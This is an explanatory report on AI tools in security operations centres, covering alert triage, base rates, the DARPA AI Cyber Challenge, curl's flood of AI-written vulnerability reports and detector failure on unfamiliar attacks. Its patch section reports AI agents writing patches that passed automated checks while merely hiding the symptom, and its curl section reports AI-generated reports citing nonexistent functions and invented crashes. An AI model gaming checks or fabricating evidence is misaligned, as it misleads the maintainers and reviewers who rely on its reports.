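# Human oversight of AI security tools: failure on novel cases, the design of review, and who is accountable

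## What AI security tools do and where people take part

AI security tools are programs that use statistical models to find attacks on computer systems and, in some products, to stop them. Some score logins, files or network traffic, some sort warnings from other software, and some search code for flaws an attacker could use. Their main users are security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them.

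A SOC is usually small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that the usual team has ten full-time people and that 79% of SOCs work around the clock. Ten people working forty-hour weeks can keep about two on duty at any hour. This partly explains the demand for software that can sort alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack.

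### One suspicious login

In an invented example, someone signs in to a finance employee's account at 3:12 on a Tuesday morning, using the correct password, from a country where the employee has never worked. Either she is travelling or somebody else has her password.

The sign-in service writes a line to its log with the time, account, network address, type of device and whether the sign-in succeeded. Nobody reviews the sign-in at this point, but someone decided earlier which logs to keep, and no later step can examine an event that was not logged. The service sends the line to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation, links related entries and lets analysts search them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner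 reports of large SIEMs that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

Next, a detector (a rule or a trained model) examines the login and raises an alert if the login meets the rule's condition or scores above a threshold. The software makes this decision using criteria that an engineer set in advance. Most of a SOC's work starts with detection. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that alerts from security software on laptops and servers trigger a response, and 78% named automated SIEM alerts. But 77% also named reports from users, so colleagues who notice something odd are still a major source of detection.

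The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close the alert or escalate it. In the usual three-tier SOC, a Tier 1 analyst does this, and might check whether the employee has a trip booked and whether the same network address turns up elsewhere. A model can now recommend the decision or make it. Ndichu and colleagues separate this kind of alert screening from detection. A screening tool receives only what the detectors have flagged, so it cannot catch an attack that they missed.

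Our analyst escalates, meaning that she passes the alert on for fuller investigation. A Tier 2 colleague searches the SIEM and finds that the session opened a payroll folder and set up a rule to forward mail to an outside address. He phones the employee, who is at home in bed. That settles it, and the verdict is his. An AI agent could have run the same searches. (Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attacks that raised no alert at all.)

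The next step is containment, which limits the attack by restricting a machine, account or network. Here, that means ending the session and disabling the account. The analyst can do this by hand or approve a playbook, which is a prepared sequence of steps. The playbook can also run without approval. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 66% of organisations had partly automated response, 13% had fully automated response and 15% had no automated response. Predefined playbooks were in use at 76% of organisations and machine learning at 36%, so "automated" often refers to a script that a person wrote beforehand rather than to AI.

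In the last stage, recovery, IT staff reset the password, delete the forwarding rule, work out what data left the organization and decide when the account is safe to reopen.

### Four kinds of tool

The detector that flagged the login could have been any of several things, and they differ in what their output means.

A fixed rule is a condition that an engineer writes by hand. For example, a rule might raise an alert when one account signs in from two countries within an hour. The same log entries always produce the same result. Whether an alert indicates a theft is still a matter of probability, because the rule will flag some thieves but also some employees whose traffic passes through a foreign server.

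With a trained classifier, a computer derives the alert condition from past examples. Engineers gather events that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, turn each one into a row of numbers (hour of day, distance from the last login, age of the device on record) and fit a model that separates the two groups. The model then gives each new event a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a score above a set threshold raises an alert. Classifiers can also screen existing alerts. Ndichu and colleagues write such a filter as a function f: ℝ^d → {pass, suppress}, where d is the number of features that describe an alert. A classifier's score can be read as the probability of an attack only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of events scored 0.8 turn out to be attacks, and even then only for events that resemble the training examples.

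An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks. Engineers fit it to a period of ordinary activity, and it scores new events by how far they depart from that activity. The 3 a.m. login would score high. But the score measures how unusual such a login is when nothing is wrong, while the analyst wants to know how likely it is that something is wrong, given this login. These can differ greatly, because an unusual event may be harmless, such as an employee logging in from her first business trip abroad.

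The newest kind of tool is the language-model agent. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting the next fragment, and an agent is such a model that chooses and runs its own searches or actions through software tools. It receives the alert, a set of written instructions and the results of each search. It produces further searches, then a written report with a verdict and, in some products, an action. The model computes probabilities for each next fragment and the program usually draws from them at random, so two runs on the same alert can involve different searches and sometimes reach different verdicts. If the report gives a 90% chance of an attack, the model generated that figure the same way as the rest of the text, and it does not represent a measured frequency unless someone has checked such figures against outcomes.

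Chat assistants use the same models but wait for an analyst's questions. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells agents, argues that human capacity therefore limits what assistants can do. His company's agents investigate on their own in read-only mode.

Products often combine several of these kinds, and buyers do not always know what they contain. Nearly 17% of Lemon's respondents could not say whether their organisation used machine learning for detection.

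### Counting the errors

All four kinds make errors in two directions. A miss (a false negative) is a real attack that the tool or reviewer treats as harmless. A false alarm (a false positive) is harmless activity treated as an attack. Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 logins, 20 of which are attacks, and raises 100 alerts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
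| Harmless | 85 (false alarms) | 9,895 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks the detector catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 15 of 100, or 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless logins that trigger an alarm, here 85 of 9,980, or about 0.9%. A vendor can truthfully quote the 0.9% even though 85 of every 100 alarms an analyst investigates are false. Accuracy is also misleading because attacks are so rare. This detector classifies 99.1% of logins correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% correctly. Lowering the alert threshold generally catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

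SOCs notice false alarms much more readily than misses. False alarms reach staff, and 73% of Lemon's respondents named them as a main challenge in detection, more than named any other. A miss may leave no visible trace until the damage appears. Teams' metrics reflect this difference. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 45% of practitioners reported tracking the time and cost that AI saved, 37% tracked precision and 25% tracked recall. Many teams can therefore show that a tool saves labour without knowing how many attacks it misses.

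### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when a tool acts, though engineers also use finer scales of autonomy. With a person in the loop, the tool proposes disabling an employee's login and waits for an analyst to approve. With a person on the loop, the tool disables the login immediately while an analyst supervises and can reverse it. With a person out of the loop, the tool acts with nobody watching, and someone may learn of it later from a record or a complaint.

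The phrases describe single decisions better than whole products. One tool may need approval to disable an account but not to close an alert. Closing an alert about a real threat means missing that threat, so a read-only agent whose verdicts nobody checks can miss as many threats as any other agent.

Figures on how much SOCs delegate to AI depend heavily on who runs the survey. Strike48, which sells AI agents, surveyed 534 security and IT leaders for a November 2026 report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 47% had people carry out or pre-approve the agents' actions, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% claimed high or full autonomy. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, only 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. The 7% is probably closer to the share of deployments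 that run without people in the loop, because "high or full" is a looser category than "fully" and Strike48 has a commercial interest in the result.

### Alert volumes and the spread of AI

Most figures on alert volumes come from companies that sell products for dealing with alerts. Prophet Security, another vendor of AI for SOCs, commissioned a survey of 250 security and IT professionals. The company's own summary, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports from the same survey that investigations take about 75 minutes on average and that 28% of alerts are never investigated. According to Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*, a poll of 1,450 professionals by Vectra AI, also a vendor, put the volume at 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from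 3,832 a year earlier, with 63% left unaddressed.

A thirtyfold gap between two surveys suggests that they reached very different organisations or counted different things as alerts. Prophet's own numbers are also hard to reconcile with a typical team. A hundred alerts a day at 75 minutes each would take 125 hours, or more than fifteen full shifts. A SOC of ten people could not do that much work even if it skipped 28% of the alerts, so it must give most of them only a quick look. It is believable that teams get more alerts than they can handle, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

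Published figures for the use of AI range even more widely, from 1% to 95%, but they measure different things. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that AI agents for SOCs had reached 1 to 5% of their market in 2025. Vectra put the share of SOC teams that use AI agents or assistants "to some degree" at 95%.

The SANS surveys are a better guide, though security companies sponsor them too. Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 practitioners found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% of SOCs had made the tools part of a defined workflow, and 43% used them without one, which usually means that individual analysts use a tool without agreed rules for checking its output. In Lemon's late 2025 survey, 45% of organisations used AI or machine learning to detect threats, up from 39% in 2024.

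Bromiley reports a steeper rise in AI use across security work generally, from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. These figures call for caution because all 536 respondents worked for organisations that were already adopting AI or planning to, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. His figures on the stage of deployment are more informative. Among users, 27% described their deployment as mature production, 33% as early production and 21% as an experiment or pilot.

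Vendor surveys are weakest as evidence of growth. Strike48 reported that the share of SOCs with agents rose from 36% in May 2026 to 74% in November, but the two figures come from different samples and perhaps different questions. The earlier figure is from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), which surveyed 100 respondents and counted agents in production for a single use case.

Adoption figures are also doubtful because vendors often count a feature as adopted once a customer has switched it on. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI reported this after interviewing practitioners and sitting through more than 30 vendor briefings; Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* (2026) summarises their report. In the production deployments they found, AI only added context to alerts and drafted summaries, and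 analysts still made the decisions. According to the better sources taken together, most SOCs used some AI by 2026, about a third had built it into their procedures, and only a small minority let it run with almost no oversight.

In Bromiley's survey, 49% of practitioners were confident in AI that classifies threats without human review, but only 30% in AI that confirms a real attack. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), he said the tools are good at structured problems and weak at novel ones that depend on context. The 3 a.m. login could be either kind, and the log line doesn't show which. This raises the question of which cases need a person. It also raises the question of whether the analyst, her employer or the company that sold the tool is accountable if the tool closes that alert while the payroll files are being stolen, or locks out an employee who really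 was travelling.

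## Which security tasks suit AI, and why

Bromiley's view that AI tools are good at structured problems and weak at novel ones is a common basis for dividing work between software and people. It fits work on alerts fairly well, but not the search for software flaws, where AI systems have found many that nobody knew about. The main reason is that a computer can often test a claimed flaw by running the program, but can rarely test an alert in a comparable way.

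### Conditions that favour a statistical model

A model that learns from examples works best when it has many past cases that resemble the new one. It can learn to recognise a fake parcel notice from thousands of earlier copies, but a SOC may have seen payroll theft only once. The labels on past cases must also be right, because a model trained on mislabelled cases reproduces the mistakes. And the data must be fairly stable, since a detector's performance tends to drop once attackers or ordinary users change their habits.

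A task also suits AI better when someone can quickly undo the model's errors, the errors do little harm in the meantime, and checking an answer takes much less effort than producing one. A model that is wrong nine times in ten can still be useful if a quick check filters out the nine wrong answers.

Four common tasks compare roughly as follows:

| Task | Similar past cases | Reliable labels | Stable data | Cheap errors | Checkable answer |
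|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting reported phishing emails | Many | Mostly | No | Mostly | Often |
| Gathering evidence | Many | Matter little | Fairly | Yes, if an analyst reads the results | Yes |
| Closing alerts | Many harmless, few attacks | Doubtful | No | No | Rarely |
| Finding software flaws | Many | Mixed | Fairly | Yes, until someone reports them | Often |

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. Sorting the emails that staff report is a good task for a model because attackers send near-identical messages to thousands of people. If the tool wrongly holds back an email, someone can release it in minutes. The tool can also open a suspicious link on an isolated machine to see whether it leads to a fake login page. The hard case is a two-line email, apparently from a supplier, that asks the finance team to pay the next invoice into a new account. It contains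 no link or attachment to test, so only a phone call to the supplier can settle whether it is genuine.

Evidence gathering is the kind of searching that the Tier 2 analyst did after the 3 a.m. login. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that follow up a first detection by fetching logs and linking records across systems. An analyst can quickly catch an invented log line by looking up each one the agent cites, but she is much less likely to notice a search that the agent should have run and didn't.

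Closing alerts is the worst fit for AI of the four tasks. The training labels come from analysts' past decisions, and Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts suppress whole groups of alerts or skim them by severity score. A model trained on those decisions will close alerts like the ones they closed, including any real attacks among them. There is also little evidence that such tools work, since only a small subset of the 87 core studies in the same survey tested a tool in a working SOC.

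### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Let p be the base rate, the share of examined events that are attacks. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, also called the false-alarm rate.

Out of N events, pN are attacks, and the detector raises an alarm on rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and it raises an alarm on f(1 − p)N of those. The probability that an alarm is real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N cancels, which leaves:

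P(attack | alarm) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has observed its effect. The result is the detector's precision.

Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. So 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

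Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 50%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies this reasoning to attacks on computers. Axelsson starts with a medical test that has the same numbers as the example above, then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day, each leaving ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector flagged every attack record, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,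 about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to have stopped paying attention by then.

He acknowledged that his attack numbers were assumptions, but a more recent measurement also found that attacks were rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 1 in 10,000, were linked to a true attack, even after detectors had filtered the raw events. A tool that screens alerts in that SOC therefore works with the same base rate as the worked example.

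Accuracy is as poor a measure of a tool that closes alerts as it is of a detector. In the worked example, only one of the 989,902 events that raise no alarm is an attack, so a tool that closed all of them would be right more than 99.999% of the time. A tool that closed every event, including all the attacks, would still be right 99.99% of the time. A SOC therefore has to test the tool on known attacks to learn how many it misses.

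More evidence can overcome a low base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by r/f. In the example r/f is 99, so one alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101. A second, independent signal of the same strength would make them nearly even.

The signals have to be independent. A foreign network address and a sign-in at an odd hour together provide less evidence than they seem to, because one business trip to Asia can cause both. A new rule that forwards mail to an outside address adds much more evidence, since travel doesn't explain it.

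### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that served as a large public test of the idea that AI handles familiar cases and people handle novel ones. In the final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches, or code changes, to remove them. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. They made most of these by hand, modelled on past ones, so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and the rules barred human help.

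According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA describes this as patching 68% of the flaws they identified, and Ghanem (2026) repeats that description in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. But 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws, and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition's code and data, later counted 25 in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12. (Many of the authors work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.)

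Some of the credit belongs to fuzzers, which engineers have long used to feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, many of them behind conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. For example, the input might have to be a valid spreadsheet or correctly compressed data. A language model can read the code that handles the input and write a short script to produce input that meets those conditions.

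This is strong evidence against the simple division of labour, though a previously unknown flaw can still be of a familiar type. The planted flaws belonged to 34 recognised types, such as memory corruption and command injection, and public code and security advisories contain many examples of those types.

Mozilla reached a similar view of the bugs that Mythos, an Anthropic model, helped it find in its Firefox browser in 2026. A reader's comment under Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Some flaws in the competition defeated every system. Triggering one pair meant working through encryption and other transformations of the input, and the language models kept making mistakes along the way. So the systems could find new examples of known kinds of flaw, but the competition offers little evidence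 about new kinds.

### A crash is a test that an alert lacks

In the competition, a system proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers could then run the program on that input. If it crashed, there was a bug, no matter how the system had found the input or how many wrong guesses it had made first. Wrong guesses used only computing time, and teams spent an average of about $152 per task.

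Running the program works like a second detector with a tiny false-alarm rate. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 of a model's guesses is right, that every right guess causes a crash, and that the crash test wrongly passes one bad guess in a million. By Bayes' rule, about 99% of the guesses that pass will be right. In the earlier example, which had the same base rate but a 1% false-alarm rate, only 1% of alarms were real.

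An analyst can't rerun a 3 a.m. login to find out who was typing. The analyst can phone the employee, who may not answer, but for a strange connection between two servers there may be nobody to phone. The analyst then has to infer what happened from logs, and a skilled attacker may have chosen actions that look ordinary in them.

A crash during testing proves that a program has a bug, but a test without a crash doesn't prove that the program is safe. Security alerts are similar. Stolen files can confirm an attack, but a search that finds nothing suspicious may have missed the evidence. Closing an alert is therefore more like declaring a program free of bugs than like finding one.

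The competition included a small test of this difference. The organisers asked the systems to judge 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, 8 of them valid and 5 invalid. Three teams marked a warning as valid mainly when they had a matching crash. Their systems could not show that the other warnings were invalid, so they submitted only 8, 7 and 1 verdicts. Two of these teams made no errors, but the third wrongly matched crashes to two invalid warnings. Two other teams let a language model decide, so their systems could judge all 13 warnings, and they got 10 and 9 right. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, but a SOC that lets a model close alerts is relying on the language model method.

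Language models have also done badly when they judged code just by reading it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which a model scored 68% on a common collection of safe and flawed code, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. The score fell to about 3% after the researchers removed duplicate and mislabelled samples, which shows how such samples can inflate test results. In another experiment, by Ullah and colleagues, trivial renaming flipped GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in about one in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well be steadier.

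Patches are harder to check than flaws because a patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working, and tests cover only some of what a program does. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the crashing inputs and asked them to write patches. They kept the patches that passed every automatic check, which meant that the program still built, the crash was gone and the functional tests passed. Two reviewers then read these patches and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

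Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by adding a fixed limit to a loop that should have ended by itself. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now. The review took two person-weeks.

### What happened to curl

The curl project shows what happens when people submit AI-written reports without checking them. It makes a program and code library for transferring data over networks, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that they have about thirty billion installations worldwide. Until early 2026, the project paid rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

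During 2025 the curl project received a flood of vulnerability reports that people had generated with language models and apparently never tested. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that blamed a function that did not exist and included an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. A report like this takes very little effort to generate, but a maintainer has to look into it before dismissing it.

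The project tried several deterrents, which Stenberg described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source software. The project used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards.

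Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that the fake reports had been practically gone since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Reports now often include a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the problem. In April, Stenberg put the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, about the same as in 2024 before the flood.

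Curl stopped offering rewards around the same time that better models arrived, so its experience alone can't show which mattered more. But people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change. His poll was informal, as he said, but it suggests that better tools were a large part of the reason for the change.

A reproducer proves only that something goes wrong. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it and how serious it is, and Stenberg's slides describe AI as still weak at this. In May 2026 the curl project received a scan of its code by Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug.

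A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of June 12, 2026 reports 22 resulting issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

A company called AISLE did much better. It reported that 28 of the 29 findings it sent curl in August were valid, and that 24 of those became CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (AISLE, 2026). These figures are the company's own, but its announcement quotes Stenberg praising the accuracy of its findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. AISLE's success may therefore come at least partly from people who check the findings before curl receives them.

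AISLE's results also show that a nearly clean scan proves little. Three months earlier, a Mythos scan had produced only one accepted vulnerability. Some of the 24 may have been in code written after that scan, but probably not all of them. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the service's own analysis rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. Each came with a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch.

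The maintainers now have too many good reports instead of too many bad ones. According to the slides, each issue takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. By mid-2026 the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In his *Daniel's week* letter of October 24, 2026, Stenberg put the latest rush at about ten a day.

According to AISLE, curl paused vulnerability reports in July to relieve its security team. On 26 October it began asking people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity.

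The curl team can't ignore the flood of reports, because some occasionally reveal serious flaws. The October release fixed curl's first high-severity vulnerability in three years and, by Stenberg's count, twenty-one lesser ones. A SOC also has to find a few serious cases among many plausible ones, but it can't stop taking alerts the way curl stopped taking reports for a while in July.

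## How detectors fail on attacks unlike their training data

A security operations center (SOC) can seldom check an alert by reproducing the event, as a programmer can with a crash, so it depends heavily on the detector's score. That score is least reliable for attacks that differ from those in the training data. Trained classifiers tend to miss such attacks, sometimes labeling them harmless with high confidence. Anomaly detectors can catch some of them, but they also flag a lot of harmless activity and can miss a careful attacker whose activity looks normal.

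### How a new attack gets a confident score

In an invented example, engineers train a classifier on a single feature, the number of megabytes an account downloads in the hour after a sign-in. The password thieves in their records set up a mail-forwarding rule and left, so each downloaded less than 3 MB. Employees downloaded between 5 and 10 MB. The trained classifier labels sign-ins below about 4 MB as attacks and those above as harmless.

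The model computes one score for each class, h for harmless and a for attack. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(harmless) = e^h / (e^h + e^a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − a)))

Suppose training produces h − a = x − 4. The model then gives a sign-in with a 7 MB download a 95% chance of being harmless and one with a 1 MB download a 95% chance of being an attack, and both answers fit the records.

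Next, a thief signs in and copies 20 MB of payroll files, twice as much as anyone in the training data downloaded. The formula gives the probability that the sign-in is harmless as 1 / (1 + e^(−16)), or about 0.9999999. The model therefore puts the chance of an attack at roughly 1 in 9 million and raises no alert. If the thief took 40 MB, the model would put that chance even lower.

The model calculates its confidence from how far a sign-in lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious activity. It doesn't account for the distance to the nearest training example, so its confidence keeps rising farther from the boundary, even where the engineers had no data. An analyst would find a huge download suspicious, but the model learned to treat large downloads as a sign of harmless activity because the thieves in its training data happened to take little.

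Real detectors use many features and more complicated models, but the problem often remains. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it occurs in a very common type of neural network. These networks divide their possible inputs into a finite number of regions and behave like a simple linear model inside each one. An input moved far enough in a straight line ends up in a region that extends forever. From there, the gap between the class scores almost always grows with distance, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

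The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, such as a count of bytes, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no features, such as whether a phone app requests the user's location. Models whose inputs have a limited range can still be confidently wrong, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Decision trees, another common type of model, give the same answer for every value beyond the last threshold they learned. In the example, a tree would classify the 20 MB download as harmless, just as it would a 10 MB one.

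*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) describes the same fault in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. A standard way of converting their scores into probabilities can give inputs a probability of about 100% across an unlimited area that contains no training data.

This undermines the safeguard of letting the model decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to an analyst, who would never see the 20 MB download. Not all networks have this fault. Hein and colleagues also showed that one family gives nearly equal probabilities to every class for inputs far from its training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a "none of these" class prevents the extreme scores. Such methods for recognising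 unfamiliar cases matter mainly when a tool decides which cases to pass to a person.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

An anomaly detector would probably flag the 20 MB download, because it is unlike the ordinary activity the detector was trained on. But it would also flag harmless changes, such as the reconfigured system in Cruz and colleagues' example, and it would miss a thief who signs in during office hours and takes 7 MB.

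In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the classic case against relying on anomaly detectors for network traffic. Researchers had published many such detectors by then, but organisations mostly used tools that looked for known attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that the task itself was unusually hard for machine learning, and they gave five reasons.

Sommer and Paxson began with the closed-world assumption, which is that the training examples cover every kind of input the model will receive. For an anomaly detector, that would require examples of every kind of ordinary activity, and the training data for a real network never includes them all. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding things that don't belong. So they expected it to detect variations on known attacks better than entirely new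 ones, although researchers usually promoted anomaly detection as a way to find new attacks.

Errors are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection, where a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a miss may let someone steal a company's data. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A spam filter must avoid discarding real mail, but letting some spam through does little harm. The problem is worse in intrusion detection because attacks are rare, for the reason Axelsson had given a decade earlier.

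The third reason is that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. If a computer sends far more data than usual, the cause could be a backup or a theft. Whether an activity is acceptable can also depend on local policy. Large file transfers between strangers' computers may be routine at a university and forbidden at a bank.

The amount of data, the mix of programs and the length of connections on a single network can also change greatly within minutes, even when no attack is in progress. Averaging over hours or days smooths out these changes, but it can hide a short attack.

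Sommer and Paxson's last reason was that detectors are hard to test. Real traffic contains private messages, so organisations rarely share it, and simulated traffic lacks the odd but harmless events that cause false alarms. Much research relied on two related public collections of simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999. They concluded that designing a sound test could be harder than building the detector.

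They recommended giving each detector a narrow task, stating which attacks it should find, and examining why it produces its results, but they didn't advise researchers to abandon machine learning.

Most of this argument still holds, particularly the part about testing. Cruz and colleagues used one of the 1999 collections in 2017 because they knew of no newer one that suited their purpose, and they warned that it had little value for judging tools on modern networks. But the argument about learning from only one class applies less directly to trained classifiers, which also learn from attacks. For classifiers, the closed-world assumption covers both classes, and the 20 MB download shows what happens when an attack violates it.

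### How random tests hide drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers call it drift when it builds up over time as attackers, employees and software change.

The usual way of testing a classifier hides its failures on new kinds of attack. Researchers shuffle several years of examples, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Suppose that a family of malware (malicious software) has 100 variants that appeared between 2014 and 2016. If the researchers train on a random 90% of their collection, about 90 of the variants will be in the training data, and the test will measure how well the classifier recognises the other ten or so. A detector in use when the first variant appeared would have had none to learn from.

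*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on Android malware detectors. The researchers tested two well-known classifiers using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured performance by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. When they shuffled the apps regardless of date, the classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

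The high share of malware in the test also inflated the results. The second classifier scored 0.97 on shuffled data in which 90% of the apps were malicious, close to the share its creators had used for their best published result. A detector that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on such a test. If a realistic 10% of the apps were malicious, the same detector would score 0.18.

Test results can also mislead if the harmless and malicious apps come from different years, because a classifier can then get an excellent score by separating them by the version of Android they were written for. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules: all training examples should be older than all test examples, harmless and malicious test examples should come from the same period, and the test should contain a realistic share of malware.

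The rules changed which detector looked best. On shuffled data, a neural network and the first classifier had similar scores. Over the two later years, the network averaged about 0.64 and the classifier 0.58, although the classifier did better for the first few months.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found that such mistakes were common even in leading research. They checked 30 papers from the field's four top conferences for ten kinds of error, and every paper had at least three. In 90%, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model had at least partly learned from information it wouldn't have had in practice, such as data from the future. More than half relied on laboratory tests alone for at least part of their evaluation.

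In one experiment, the reviewers trained a detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96% of the malware. In another, they trained and tested it with both kinds of app from Google's store, and it caught 85%. One of the first detector's strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google's store, so it had partly learned where an app came from.

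In the other experiment, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of neural networks, on a recording of an attack on a small network. They compared it with a simple rule that checked only whether the number of packets (small units of network data) in each ten-second period was within the usual range. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88% of the attack traffic and the simple rule caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that the recording was a poor test of either method.

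*TESSERACT* and the review aren't fully independent, because some of the same people worked on both. But the reviewers contacted 135 authors whose papers they had criticised, and all 49 who replied accepted that their own paper might contain at least one of the errors.

### Have newer detectors narrowed the gap?

More studies now train detectors on older data and test them on newer data, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still describes bias in the dates and composition of data as invalidating a large fraction of published results. It also notes that most security datasets cover too short a period to show drift. Android apps are an exception because a public archive holds millions of them with dates. The best measurements of drift are therefore for malicious files, and there is much less evidence about logins or SOC alerts.

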